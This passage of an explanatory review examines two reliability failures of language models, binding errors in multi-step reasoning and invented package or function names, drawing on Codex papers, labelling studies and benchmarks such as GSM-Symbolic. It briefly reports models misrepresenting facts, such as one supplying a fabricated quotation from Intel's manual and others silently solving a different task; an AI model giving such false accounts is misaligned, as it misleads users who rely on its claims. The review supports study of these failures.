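# Losing track of variables and inventing library functions: two reliability failures of large language models

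## The two failures, and the terms needed to discuss them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text or computer code and produces what is likely to come next. People use LLMs to solve mathematical problems, write software and work out what existing software does. Each step in this work depends on the exact results of earlier steps. Since 2021, researchers have documented two errors that LLMs make in these tasks. The models lose track of what a variable currently stands for, and they write calls to nonexistent functions or instructions to install nonexistent software.

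The first failure is losing track of a variable's current value. For example, a problem might define x = 3 and y = x + 4, then change x to y − 2, and require z = x × y. Here y is 7, the new x is 5, and z is 35. A model that keeps using the old x multiplies 3 by 7 and answers 21. This error is hard to see because the multiplication is correct.

As an example of the second failure, suppose someone asks for Python code that fits a straight line to some data, and the model writes `np.linear_regression(X, y)`. Here `np` is the usual abbreviation for NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. NumPy has no `linear_regression` function, so Python stops at that line with an error.

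The name is a good guess, though, which is much of the problem. NumPy's documentation describes a function that can do the job once the user has arranged the data as a matrix, but it is called `numpy.linalg.lstsq`. SciPy, another scientific library, has `scipy.stats.linregress`. Python's built-in `statistics` module has contained a `linear_regression(x, y)` since version 3.10, and *bpo-45766*, a change to Python's own code, gave it an extra option in version 3.11. So the words, the inputs and their order all exist in real libraries, and the only error is placing the function in NumPy.

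A *variable binding* is the link between a name and the value or operation it currently stands for. A model makes a *binding error* when it uses a wrong, outdated or swapped value even though the text in front of it gives the right one or lets a reader work it out. *State tracking* means keeping a set of bindings correct as successive steps change them. An *invented name* is a name that a model writes for a package, module, function or parameter that does not exist. Researchers mostly call this error package, library or API hallucination (an API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions that a piece of software offers to other programs).

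### What a model works with

LLMs handle text in *tokens*, which are often shorter than words. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) gives the example of "unbelievable", which might be split into "un", "believe" and "able". A model produces its output one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. It produces function names the same way, without consulting a list of NumPy's functions unless someone has connected it to one.

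The *context* is the sequence of tokens the model receives as input. It holds the user's question, any standing instructions, the earlier conversation and whatever the model has written so far. An LLM by itself carries nothing else over from one exchange to the next. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) uses *context window* for the hard limit on how many tokens the model can take in at once.

This matters for variables because adding a line to the context doesn't overwrite an old value, as an assignment does in a computer's memory. When Python executes `x = y - 2`, it replaces the 3 stored for x with 5. In the context, the line `x = 3` stays where it was, the new line appears further down, and the number 5 doesn't appear until it is written out. A model therefore has to use the right line for x and ignore the wrong one, which is still there. *Context Compaction Theory* also describes "context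 rot", a decline in the quality of reasoning as the context grows, which can begin well before the text reaches the window's hard limit.

A model's *parameters* are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. There are usually many billions of them, and their count is the model's *scale*. These numbers hold everything the model retains from its training text, from grammar to the names of NumPy's functions, but nobody can look up a name such as `linear_regression` in them to check whether it is there. Programmers also use "parameter" for an input that a function accepts, such as `rcond` in `numpy.linalg.lstsq`. Models can invent parameters in this second sense by calling a real function with an option that the function doesn't have.

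*Thinking* means producing intermediate reasoning text before the answer. Models trained to do this are called reasoning models. For the problem above, the intermediate text might record that y is 7 and that x has therefore become 5. The 5 is then a token in the context like any other. The term implies nothing about whether the model has a mind, and the intermediate text can contain errors.

### Functions, modules, packages and registries

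The vocabulary of software needs some care as well, because "package" has two meanings and the difference turns out to matter for safety. A *function* is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result. A *module* groups functions and other code so that other programs can import them, and a *library* is a body of such code that its authors offer for reuse. A *package*, as the word is used from here on, is the unit that a programmer installs by name. It comes from a *registry*, a public store of packages: PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript, crates.io for Rust. (The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* prefers "package index" for what other languages call a registry.)

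NumPy is installed and imported under the same name. The command `pip install numpy` fetches the package from PyPI, and `import numpy` makes it available inside a program. Within the package, `numpy.linalg` is a module, and `lstsq` is a function in that module.

The name used to install a Python package does not always match the name used to import it. Pillow, a popular image-processing library, is installed as `Pillow` but imported as `PIL`, because it began as an offshoot of an older library and kept the old import name so that existing users could switch easily. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* explains that matching names are only a convention. PyPI requires each package name to be unique but does not require the modules inside to match it, so two packages can supply modules with the same name, and one package can supply several modules.

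An import line therefore does not identify the package to install. The guide warns against installing the package `foo` merely because some code contains `import foo`, since that package may be unintended and possibly malicious. The warning is meant for human programmers and does not mention LLMs, but a user whose model writes `import foo` is in the same position and may have less reason to suspect anything.

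Whether a model has invented a name can also depend on the date and on the version installed on the user's machine. PyPI is open to all Python developers, so someone may later register a package name that nobody holds today. Functions change between versions, too. For example, `linear_regression` in the `statistics` module gained an option in Python 3.11 that causes an error in Python 3.10.

### The Codex papers of 2021 and 2022

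*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), a paper from OpenAI, reports both failures in its short section on limitations. The paper introduced Codex, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained further on public Python code from the hosting site GitHub. A production version powered GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. With one attempt per problem, the largest of the basic Codex models solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written programming problems, while GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier general model, solved none.

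One of its examples is a function with four inputs, x, y, z and w. According to the docstring (the plain-language description at the top of a Python function), the function should add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of all four numbers. Codex correctly computed `t = y + 3` and `u = x - 4`, but then it set `v = z * w` and returned `v`.

With x = 5, y = 1, z = 2 and w = 6, the right answer is 1 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, but the code returns 12. The missing subtraction is a binding error in the strict sense: the instruction was to subtract 4 from both x and w, but the code did so only for x. Leaving `t` and `u` out of the product looks more like a dropped instruction, although one could also say the code failed to link x to its new value `u`. Real outputs are often mixed in this way. Chen and colleagues observed such mistakes especially when a docstring contained many operations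 and variables, but they gave no rate.

They did measure something related. They wrote 13 simple operations on a string, such as converting it to lowercase, removing every letter e, or reversing the order of the words. Each operation had a one-line description and a one-line implementation. They joined several descriptions to make a docstring of any desired length, and joined the matching lines of code to make a correct solution. The order of the operations can matter. For example, "Eve" becomes "v" if the program converts to lowercase and then removes each e, but "ev" if it removes each e first.

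Chen and colleagues found that the share of correct programs fell by a factor of roughly 2 to 3 with each operation added to the chain. At that pace, the pass rate for five operations would be between 1/16 and 1/81 of the rate for one. They called this uncharacteristic of a human programmer, who should be able to write a chain of any length if they can write a chain of two.

The result is striking, but it is easy to read too much into the shape of the curve. If every added operation carries the same fixed chance of failure, and the failures are independent, the chance of a fully correct program is that of a single success multiplied by itself once per operation, which is already an exponential fall. Humans who slip at a constant rate would produce the same kind of curve, only a far flatter one. So the test shows that Codex failed very often per added operation; it does not show that the model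 became more confused as the chain went on. (Later work often reports the horizon length, the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run drops below a set level, usually 50%.)

The task also isn't a pure test of state tracking. The only variable is the string, and Codex didn't have to work out its value. It had to write the right lines in the right order, and Python computed the value by running them. A model could fail by skipping or misunderstanding an instruction, without confusing two values.

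The paper says less about invented names. It states that Codex can call functions, variables and attributes that are undefined or outside the scope of the codebase, but does not report how often this happens. In one sample in the appendix, Codex was asked to count even and odd palindromes and wrote a loop that relied on `is_palindrome`, `is_odd` and `is_even`, none of which Python provides. However, the software in the paper's main tests stopped the model as soon as it began to define another function, so Codex may have been about to write these three functions itself.

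Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem more systematically in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. Hazard analysis comes from safety-critical engineering, where specialists identify what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. To judge likelihood, Khlaaf and colleagues first had to establish what Codex could do. They reported encouraging results on tasks with two or three related variables but trouble with four or more, especially when the prompt was unusual. Even the failed tasks had fairly short descriptions.

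The threshold of four is somewhat doubtful. The test problems were qualitative, a human expert had to interpret the outputs, and the paper gives no pass rates for these problems. Khlaaf and colleagues also expected the difficulty to persist unless a similar description appeared fairly often in the training data, which suggests that the model may have failed partly because the tasks were unfamiliar. Tasks with four interlocking variables are probably rarer in public code than tasks with two, and the paper does not separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of the number of variables.

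The same analysis repeats the finding about undefined functions, variables and attributes, this time including names outside the libraries in use. It also reports that Codex quite often recommended modules from libraries that neither the user nor the model had imported. This fault is milder than an invented name because, if the library is real, adding one import line fixes the code.

The second paper's five authors all co-wrote the first, the Codex paper, and both papers describe the same family of models, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Newer models have long since replaced that family. The descriptions of the two failures from 2021 and 2022 are still useful, but the numbers are a poor guide to current models, which researchers have measured separately.

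### Where the missing information is

The two failures differ in where a correct answer could come from. In the opening problem, a careful reader can work out that x is 35 from the four lines of text alone. A request to fit a straight line, however, doesn't contain the information needed to tell whether `np.linear_regression` exists. That information is in NumPy's code and documentation, and unless someone supplies these, the model has only what its parameters retain from training.

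The contrast has exceptions. If a user pastes the documentation into the context, the list of real functions is in the text too. Anyone who has the whole program can also see whether it defines its own helper function. But the contrast holds for an ordinary request that involves an ordinary library.

If that difference determines which remedy works, then remedies that make better use of the existing text, such as thinking, should help a lot with variables but only a little with invented names, and supplying documentation should do the opposite. If it doesn't, a single remedy, perhaps a larger model or a tool that runs the code and returns the errors, might be enough for both failures.

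## How to tell which failure an output shows

The first step in labelling an output is to find the first line that is wrong, which is often several lines above the place where the failure becomes visible. A solution may end in the wrong number, or a program may stop with an error message, because later lines built on an earlier mistake.

### Wrong answers in mathematics

In one example problem, a tank holds 120 litres of water and loses 45 to a leak, and then a pump adds a third of what is left. The tank holds 75 litres after the leak and the pump adds 25, so it ends with 100.

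Suppose a model writes "a third of what is left is 120 ÷ 3 = 40" and finishes with 75 + 40 = 115. This is a binding error, because the plan and the division are right but 120 is the old value of "what is left". If the model instead writes 75 ÷ 3 = 35 and gets 110, it has used the right value but made an arithmetic error. If it correctly finds 25 but then subtracts it and gets 50, the plan is wrong.

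A reader can confirm that label by correcting the value in the suspect line and redoing the lines below it, changing nothing else. Here, replacing 120 with 75 gives 25 and then 100, so the wrong value was the only fault.

The classification also depends on the wording of the solution. If the model had written that the pump adds a third of the *original* amount, 120 would have been the correct value for that plan, and the error would be a misreading of the problem, which counts as a wrong plan. Miscopying a number, such as writing 57 for 75, counts as a binding error because the right number was in the text, even though 57 was never the value of anything.

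If the model gives only its final answer, any label for the failure is a guess. An answer of 115 is what the outdated value gives, but a different error could produce the same number.

### Wrong code

The rule about the first wrong line also applies to programs. Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, sorted 5,072 bugs from seven models into types. They labelled each program by its first piece of incorrect code, reasoning that an early mistake influences what the model writes next.

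For code, the labelling can go like this:

1. Find the first faulty line. The line in the error message is only where the program stopped.
2. For each name on that line, ask who should have defined it: the program itself, the user's wider project, or the makers of a library.
3. If the name should come from outside the program, check whether it exists in the installed version. If it doesn't, and never did in any version, the model invented it.
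4. If the name exists, compare the call with the documentation. The model may have misused a real function.
5. If the outside names are all real and the calls are correct, check the values. A value that contradicts the text in front of the model is a binding error, and most of what remains is faulty logic.

Python can do part of step 3. The expression `hasattr(np, "linear_regression")` returns `False` if NumPy has no such function, and `inspect.signature` lists the parameters of most functions. For a package, looking up the name on the registry's website and reading the description is safer than installing it.

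A forgotten import line does not count as an invented name. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) gives the example of a C++ program that uses the real type `std::function` without including the file that defines it.

### Two definitions of a code hallucination

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) proposed asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it refers to. If so, the fault is an ordinary error, such as a wrong boundary condition in a sorting program, where the algorithm is real and only a detail needs correcting. They call the fault a hallucination when the reference itself has to be replaced, as when code imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, which does not exist.

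The test is somewhat unclear about how precisely to describe what the code refers to. A debugger could replace `np.linear_regression` with `np.linalg.lstsq`, and the code would still refer to NumPy and fit a straight line. If "what it refers to" means the library or the statistical method, the debugger has succeeded, and the invented function was a mere error. The `torchtext` example points to a stricter reading, in which the exact name in the code must stay the same, since `torchtext` is a real library and only the module is missing.

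*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as code that would work if the things the model imagined were real. It counts libraries, functions and parameters that don't exist, as well as data types that the library's definition rules out. It excludes syntax errors, which it compares to grammatical mistakes in ordinary language.

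This definition is narrower in one respect than that of Dasu and colleagues, who also count false claims, such as code that supposedly factors numbers quickly by a nonexistent "Jordan-Perron" method, even if every function in the code is real. It is also narrower than that of Miranda-Pena and colleagues on data types. One of their examples passes a list of pairs, `[(3,3),(3,4)]`, to `np.random.choice`, which accepts only a one-dimensional array, and they count this as an imaginary feature. Under the perfect-debugger test it is an ordinary error, because a perfect debugger could keep the same function, use it to choose a position in the list and then look up the pair.

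For choosing a remedy, it seems better to separate wrong data types from invented names. Checking against a list of NumPy's real functions would expose `np.linear_regression` but not a misuse of `np.random.choice`, which is a real function. The word "hallucination" is a poor guide to which failure occurred. Dou and colleagues use it for a category whose example is a function that should test whether a number is divisible by 11 but does irrelevant arithmetic on its digits. That function contains no invented names.

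### Names that the program should define itself

Programming contests often ask for the remainder when a very large answer is divided by a fixed number, which contestants usually store in a constant called `MOD`. Dou and colleagues show a program that ends with `return result % MOD` but never defines `MOD`. This is a lost variable, though it can look like an invented name. The program should have defined `MOD` itself, the problem statement normally gives its value, and adding that one line would be the only change needed to fix the error. Dou and colleagues classify the error as "Definition Missing", which they separate from the misuse of library functions. "Definition Missing" accounted for at most 7.9% of any model's answers on any of their four sets of tasks.

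Nogueira and colleagues found a Java program that defines the constant in the wrong place. One function sets `MOD` to 1000003, and another, `modInverse(long a, int m)`, returns `x % MOD`, although a Java function cannot use a constant defined inside another function. The number `modInverse` needed was probably already available as its parameter `m`, which would make this a clear case of a lost binding.

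Losing track of a variable can also look like inventing a function. In another example from Dou and colleagues, a function receives a tuple (a sequence that a program cannot alter) called `tup` and calls `tup.sort()`. Python stops with the message that a tuple has no attribute `sort`. Lists do have a `sort` function, so the model didn't make the name up. It seems to have lost track of what type `tup` was.

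Dou and colleagues label this as misuse of a library function. Miranda-Pena and colleagues would count it as a hallucination, because they measure hallucinations by four Python error types, including the `AttributeError` raised here. They wouldn't count the undefined `MOD`, which raises a `NameError`. This distinction is right only for classifying symptoms. The underlying failure in both cases was that the model lost information about a variable, which error types alone can't show.

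### Names that exist elsewhere, or used to

`tf.Session()` and `from sklearn.externals import joblib` are outdated, although Miranda-Pena and colleagues list both among their examples of invented features. The first version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow had `tf.Session`, and older releases of scikit-learn, also a machine-learning library, supplied `joblib` under `sklearn.externals`. Installing an older release makes the code run again, which is impossible for a name that never existed.

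A model can also use a real feature that is newer than the user's installation, such as the option that `statistics.linear_regression` gained in Python 3.11. A label should therefore include a version number or, for a package, a date. Dasu and colleagues call such hallucinations "relative" because they are false now but could become true, unlike a claim that a program violates a mathematical theorem, which will always be false.

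An import can fail because the module isn't installed or because it doesn't exist, and only in the second case has the model invented a name. The missing-module category described by Miranda-Pena and colleagues covers both cases. Their example is `import numpy_indexed`, but PyPI has a package called `numpy-indexed` that supplies this module, so it probably wasn't installed.

Looking up the import name in the registry can make a correct line look wrong or an invented package look real. The package for `import PIL` is called Pillow, so a labeller who searches only for "PIL" may reject a correct line. Dasu and colleagues report an example of the opposite error, in which one model, MiniMax-M2.7, recommended `pip install pywfm` for reading files from an oscilloscope. PyPI does have a package called `pywfm`, but it dates from 2015 and implements an unrelated statistical technique. The model had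 in effect invented a package whose name happened to be taken. The labeller has to judge the install command and the import line separately, and check that the package does what the model recommended it for.

Names defined in the user's own project can't be checked against a public registry. If a model writes `board.isShipSunk(x, y)` for a student extending a Battleship game, whether that function exists depends on the game's code. *Learning to Code with Context* (Borghoff, Minas and Schopp, 2025) reports a survey of students who had to extend such a game for a university course. The freely available AI tools had no information about the course's sample program or its documents, and according to the survey, they almost never gave helpful answers about the program.

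If `isShipSunk` doesn't exist, it is an invented name whether or not the relevant file was in the context. The file's presence is still worth recording, because without the file the model could only guess. If the model had the file and overlooked the real functions in it, supplying more documentation may not help much.

### Real functions and false claims

Python's `round(2.5)` returns 2 because Python rounds halves to the nearest even number. If a model uses `round` in a program that should round halves up, the function exists and the input is valid, so this is neither an invented name nor a binding error. Dasu and colleagues classify such a case as an error if the chosen function could meet the requirement on some reading, and as a hallucination if the model claims behaviour that the function lacks. A comment such as "rounds halves up" would therefore turn the error into a hallucination,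 although the program would run exactly as before.

The comment makes matters worse for the user, who now has a false reason not to check. In one example, a user asked for code that relied on a guarantee about when one part of an Intel processor sees data written by another. Intel processors do not give this guarantee, but the model gpt-oss 120B supplied a quotation, supposedly from Intel's manual, that stated it. Under the labelling procedure, a real function with a false description counts as misuse. As with an invented name, the facts that would correct it are in the documentation and usually not in the user's request.

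Optimisation models raise a similar problem, but with two texts instead of one, the formulas and the code. The formulas define which quantities can be chosen, what limits apply to them and what to maximise or minimise. Someone translates the formulas into code, and a program called a solver then finds the best choice. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks separately whether the formulas match the problem and whether the code matches the formulas.

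Suppose the problem limits a machine to 40 hours a week. If the formula has 40 and the code has 60, the code contains a binding error, because the right value was a few lines above. If the formula already has 60, the error is in the formula, and the code is a faithful translation of it.

Sometimes the code alone doesn't show which failure occurred. For example, the SciPy function `scipy.optimize.linprog` assumes that no variable can be negative unless the user sets other limits. If the formula lets a variable go down to −10 and the code sets no limits, the model may have lost track of the −10 (a binding error) or misunderstood `linprog`'s default (misuse). An explanation in the output might show which one happened. Without an explanation, the accurate label is "unclear".

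An output can reach the correct final number and still contain an error, since a wrong limit doesn't change the result if the best choice lies well inside it. Li and colleagues found that, for some models, up to 31.1% of the answers with the right optimal value misstated the problem or departed from the formulas. They call all these errors hallucinations, even when every name in the code is real.

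### How well labellers agree

Looking up a name in the library shows whether it exists. Labels that depend on judgement are less reliable, and the studies that measured agreement between labellers covered rather different questions.

Dasu and colleagues used another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to judge whether each response was a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer. On 138 responses, it agreed with human labels 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.91. These figures probably overstate the judge's reliability, because a single author did the human labelling and re-examined every disagreement with the judge before the final comparison. The judge also had a note explaining why each request was impossible, which nobody has when checking ordinary output.

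Most of the disagreements concerned invented functions attributed to real packages, such as `Jose.JWS.sign` in the package `jose`. In five of the eight disagreements in the final comparison, the judge reported a hallucination where the person had chosen the label "correct", so the person may sometimes have missed one. The person and the judge agreed much less often about how the model had behaved (67% of 42 hallucinations), for instance whether it had added a warning or solved a different task without saying so. They agreed in 29 of 30 cases about the stage at which the fault would be noticed, and this time the person had not seen the judge's labels.

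Finer categories are even harder to assign. Dou and colleagues gave 100 faulty programs to five software experts working alone and to five others who could read GPT-4's suggestions about the cause. Measured against double-checked labels, the unaided experts were right 91.7% of the time on the finest categories and the assisted experts 84.4%. The paper's text says the assistance improved accuracy, but accuracy was lower with it in these results. Some annotators had accepted GPT-4's suggestions without studying the code. GPT-4 alone scored 5.2% on the finest categories and 35.7% on coarser ones. It is several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to how well current models would do as judges, but people can rely too heavily on a newer model just as easily.

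In the study by Miranda-Pena and colleagues, two annotators agreed with an average kappa of 0.79, but they were judging whether and why a checking tool could catch a fault, not whether the fault was a hallucination. None of these three studies tested whether people can agree on which errors are wrong values, wrong arithmetic or wrong plans. In Dou and colleagues' scheme, a program that runs but uses an outdated value would most naturally fall under "Misunderstanding and Logic Error", the largest category for most of the models they tested, so we can't tell from their figures how common binding errors were.

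The request can also be at fault. In their samples from two of three benchmarks, Miranda-Pena and colleagues traced more than a third of the apparent hallucinations to unclear instructions about inputs or outputs. In one common case, the request mentioned a "Dataset", the model wrote code for a table, and the test supplied a NumPy array. Code written for a table can raise an `AttributeError` when given an array, as can a call to an invented function, so a labeller should reread the request before attributing the error to the model.

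## How to test whether a model keeps track of variables

Binding errors are hard to count in ordinary outputs, because a labeller often can't tell which value the model was using. Most tests therefore use problems generated by a short program. The program computes the right answer, and it can also compute the answer a model would give if it used an outdated value or swapped two names.

### Chains of assignments and objects in boxes

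RULER, a benchmark for long inputs that Hsieh and colleagues published in 2024, includes a variable-tracking task. The model reads a long stretch of filler text with lines such as `X1 = 12345`, `X2 = X1` and `X3 = X2` scattered through it, and must list every variable whose value is 12345. Chains that start from other numbers can be added as distractors. No variable changes and nothing needs to be calculated, so the task isolates the skill of following a reference from one name to the next.

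*When Context Changes* (2026) reports 400 baseline runs on this task. On average, the model recovered 36.7% of what it should have listed, and 99.5% of the failed answers included something from the wrong chain. When the model failed, it therefore usually mixed up chains and rarely just stopped following the right one too early.

Tests that change the contents of containers can show whether a model gives outdated answers, which RULER can't do because nothing in it goes out of date. Entity Tracking, which Kim and Schuster introduced in 2023, describes the contents of several boxes, changes them step by step, and asks what a box holds at the end. In 600 baseline runs, *When Context Changes* found that 47.3% of answers gave the full contents correctly, and that 25.9% of the wrong answers exactly matched what the box had held earlier. The second figure probably understates the role of old information,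 because it excludes answers that mix an old object with a new one. On BABILong, which hides short stories about people and objects in long texts, only 1.4% of wrong answers matched an earlier state, so most errors there must have had some other cause, perhaps a failure to find the relevant sentences.

A wrong answer can reveal which mistake a model made if each likely mistake leads to a different answer. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) applies this idea in StateMemBench, a benchmark for memory systems, which store facts for a model to use later. Small programs each answer the questions by following one wrong rule, such as picking the value that the text mentions most often, or keeping a computed result after one of its inputs has changed. A question can detect a mistake only if the corresponding wrong rule gives a wrong answer to it.

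For example, suppose a hall has 12 rows of 20 seats, 240 seats in all, and the owner then adds 3 rows. The hall now has 300 seats. An answer of 240 means the model didn't recompute the total, and 243 suggests it added rows to seats.

The same item in Python would have a different answer. After `rows = 12`, `seats = rows * 20` and `rows = 15`, `seats` is still 240, because Python computes the product once and stores the number. A tester has to make clear which rule applies. It also helps to include items where the old value is still right, since a model that updates everything would otherwise get full marks. StateMemBench has such cases, where a model gets the wrong answer only if it updates a value that should stay the same.

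Arithmetic also complicates these tests, and *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) separates it from tracking unusually well. The task is to compute MD5, an old checksum algorithm that keeps four numbers, a, b, c and d. Each step calculates a new value for b and moves the old b to c, the old c to d and the old d to a. A "driver" carried the four numbers from step to step, and "workers" did the arithmetic. Because the exact value at every point is known, the researchers could trace each failed run to a single original error.

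Most failed runs went wrong when the driver moved numbers to the wrong places or skipped or repeated a step. Arithmetic errors were rare, and a vote among repeated calculations could correct them. Some runs collapsed within 12 to 24 steps because the surrounding software had not passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it. A tester should rule that out before attributing a failure to the model.

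### Three small worlds

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) introduces three tasks that are easy for people. In LinearWorld, three people stand in a line and swap places, and the question is whether one is now to the left or right of another. In HandSwap, three people exchange what they hold. In Lights, five switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off.

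A HandSwap item might start with A holding an apple, B a banana and C nothing. C swaps with B, then A swaps with C, then C swaps with A. C holds the banana after the first swap, the apple after the second and the banana again after the third. A model that ignored the swaps would answer that C holds nothing.

Rezaee and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3, all now several generations old. They ran 50 sequences per task and asked a question after each number of updates from 0 to 10. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after ten updates, first without and then with an instruction to write out the reasoning. The last row is a control, showing the score for answering from the starting state and ignoring every update.

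| Model | LinearWorld | HandSwap | Lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53 / 47 | 38 / 36 | 45 / 53 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 / 41 | 42 / 38 | 41 / 78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44 / 52 | 36 / 34 | 66 / 52 |
| Llama 3 70B | 52 / 84 | 24 / 62 | 68 / 98 |
| GPT-4o | 100 / 96 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98 |
| Ignores all updates | 52 | 34 | 44 |

Guessing gives about 50% accuracy on LinearWorld and Lights and 33% on HandSwap, so the three weaker models did no better than guessing on the two swapping tasks after ten updates. GPT-3.5's accuracy had already fallen to between 45% and 48% after two updates.

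The questions with no updates are a control for whether a model understands the format. Nearly every model answered them almost perfectly, so those models understood it. Llama 3 8B got only 46% of them right on LinearWorld (70% with written reasoning), so its scores on that task's questions with updates are weak evidence of how well it tracks variables.

Lights was easier for Llama 3 70B than the other two tasks, perhaps because each switch sets a light to on or off regardless of its previous state. A solver therefore only needs to find the last press that affected the room in question. This shortcut doesn't work for swaps, because what C holds after a swap depends on what the other person held before it.

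Rezaee and colleagues found another shortcut when they replaced swaps with moves such as "5 units to the left". The models did better, although the task now involved arithmetic. The models collected all of one person's moves and added them up at once, which works because the order of additions doesn't matter. The same applies to tests that ask for a running sum. A test of whether a model applies changes in order has to use changes whose order affects the answer.

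A random question can also be too easy. When the researchers put five people in the line instead of three, accuracy didn't fall, probably because the question was more often about two people who were still in their original order. So they added a version that asks only about pairs whose order has changed. The gap between the two versions was widest for models that did well after a few updates and badly after many.

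### Word problems with new names and numbers

The best-known test of this kind uses school mathematics. GSM8K, released in 2021, is a collection of more than 8,000 word problems that require only the four basic operations. Because it is public, its questions and answers may have been in models' training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, and added conditions to keep the answers sensible. They generated 50 versions of each template and tested 25 models on them, giving eight worked examples before each question.

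Accuracy fell for most models. Gemma2-9b, for instance, went from 87.0% on the original 100 questions to 79.1% on the new versions, and Phi-2 went from 53.0% to 41.4%. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%). Changing only the names lowered accuracy less than changing only the numbers.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made some questions longer. One template asks for the price of a 60-minute call at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. A longer version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes and takes 25% off any bill above $10, so the call costs $24 before the discount and $18 after it. When two clauses were added, Gemma2-9b-it's score fell from 79.1% to 41.8%, while that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, went from 92.7% to 94.0%. Added clauses give a model more intermediate results to keep track of, but they also require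 more planning and arithmetic, so the drop doesn't measure binding errors alone.

The most quoted result came from questions with a clause that looks relevant but isn't. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On questions of this type, GPT-4o got 63.1% and o1-preview 77.4%, while Phi-3-mini's score fell by more than 65%. Showing the models eight worked versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause helped some but not others.

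The kiwi answer shows a planning error, not a binding error. All the values (44, 58, 88 and 5) are correct and assigned to the right things, but the model shouldn't have subtracted. These questions test whether a model ignores irrelevant details.

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current models cannot perform genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

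### How much of GSM-Symbolic survives

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the main comparison in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* on 20 of the models, all open-weight with at most 27 billion parameters. They left out the longer questions and the irrelevant clauses.

Their main concern was that 50 versions of one hard question tend to be hard together, so they don't amount to 50 independent pieces of evidence. Their statistical model gives each template its own level of difficulty:

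log(p / (1 − p)) = template difficulty + b × (1 for a new version, 0 for the original)

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and b is the effect of asking a new version of the question. To see how much b depends on which 100 questions were used, Długosz and colleagues refitted the statistical model 2,000 times, each time on templates drawn at random from the set.

Of the 20 models, 19 did worse on the new versions, but the drop was statistically significant for only 8. Twenty tests at the 5% level should produce about one false positive even if the new versions are no harder. After a correction for this, only phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, was still significant.

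A non-significant drop may still be real, and 19 drops out of 20 need an explanation. But all the models answered the same questions, so anything that makes the new versions slightly harder would lower nearly all their scores. Długosz and colleagues found one such cause: the numbers in the new versions tend to be larger. They measured the size of a question's numbers by adding their base-10 logarithms, so 120 and 45 give 2.08 + 1.65 = 3.73, and each extra digit adds about one. Once they allowed for number size, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

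Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this point and judged it minor, since Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9% of its written calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. But on problems with four calculations, that 0.6-point difference would lower accuracy by about two percentage points.

The largest fall in the 2024 results may be a mistake in the table. The table lists Gemma-7b at 50.0% on the originals and 25.6% on the new versions. It also lists exactly 25.6%, with the same standard deviation, for Gemma-7b-it, a variant that scored only 33.0% on the originals. When Długosz and colleagues ran Gemma-7b, it scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the new versions. They suggest that updated model files explain most of the differences between the two studies, but for this model a copying error seems more likely to me than two variants getting identical results by chance.

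Długosz and colleagues also tried four other prompt formats on the eight models with significant drops. In five of the eight, the drop was no longer significant under any of the new formats, so it had depended on the exact style of the worked examples. The most relevant case for variables is gemma-2b, a model with 2 billion parameters. With plainly reworded examples, it scored 21.0% on the originals and 10.9% on the new versions. With examples that first list every quantity under the heading "Given", it scored 12.0% and 14.5%. They take this as a sign that variable binding is fragile and that the written list helps the model keep track of which value belongs to what.

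That may be right, but the evidence is rather weak. The gap closed largely because the score on the originals fell by nine points. Also, a model that fails more than 80% of the problems has many other difficulties.

The evidence for an arithmetic problem is stronger for phi-2. Its drop disappeared when it wrote Python functions and Python calculated the result. This alone wouldn't rule out a binding problem, because code also makes a model write each value next to a name, as in `trees_now = 15`. However, the "Given" list does the same, and phi-2 still fell from 63.0% to 46.0% with it.

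So the 2024 claim of a general drop on fresh questions doesn't hold for most of these models individually, and the explanation differs among the few where it does. The re-evaluation didn't examine the results on longer questions and irrelevant clauses, so those still stand. Neither paper provides enough evidence for the conclusion about genuine reasoning. In a reply to earlier critics, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question should get it right every time, even when the names change, so even random variation between versions counts against the models. That is a fair test of perfect consistency, but a system can reason without passing it.

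### Renamed variables and odd names

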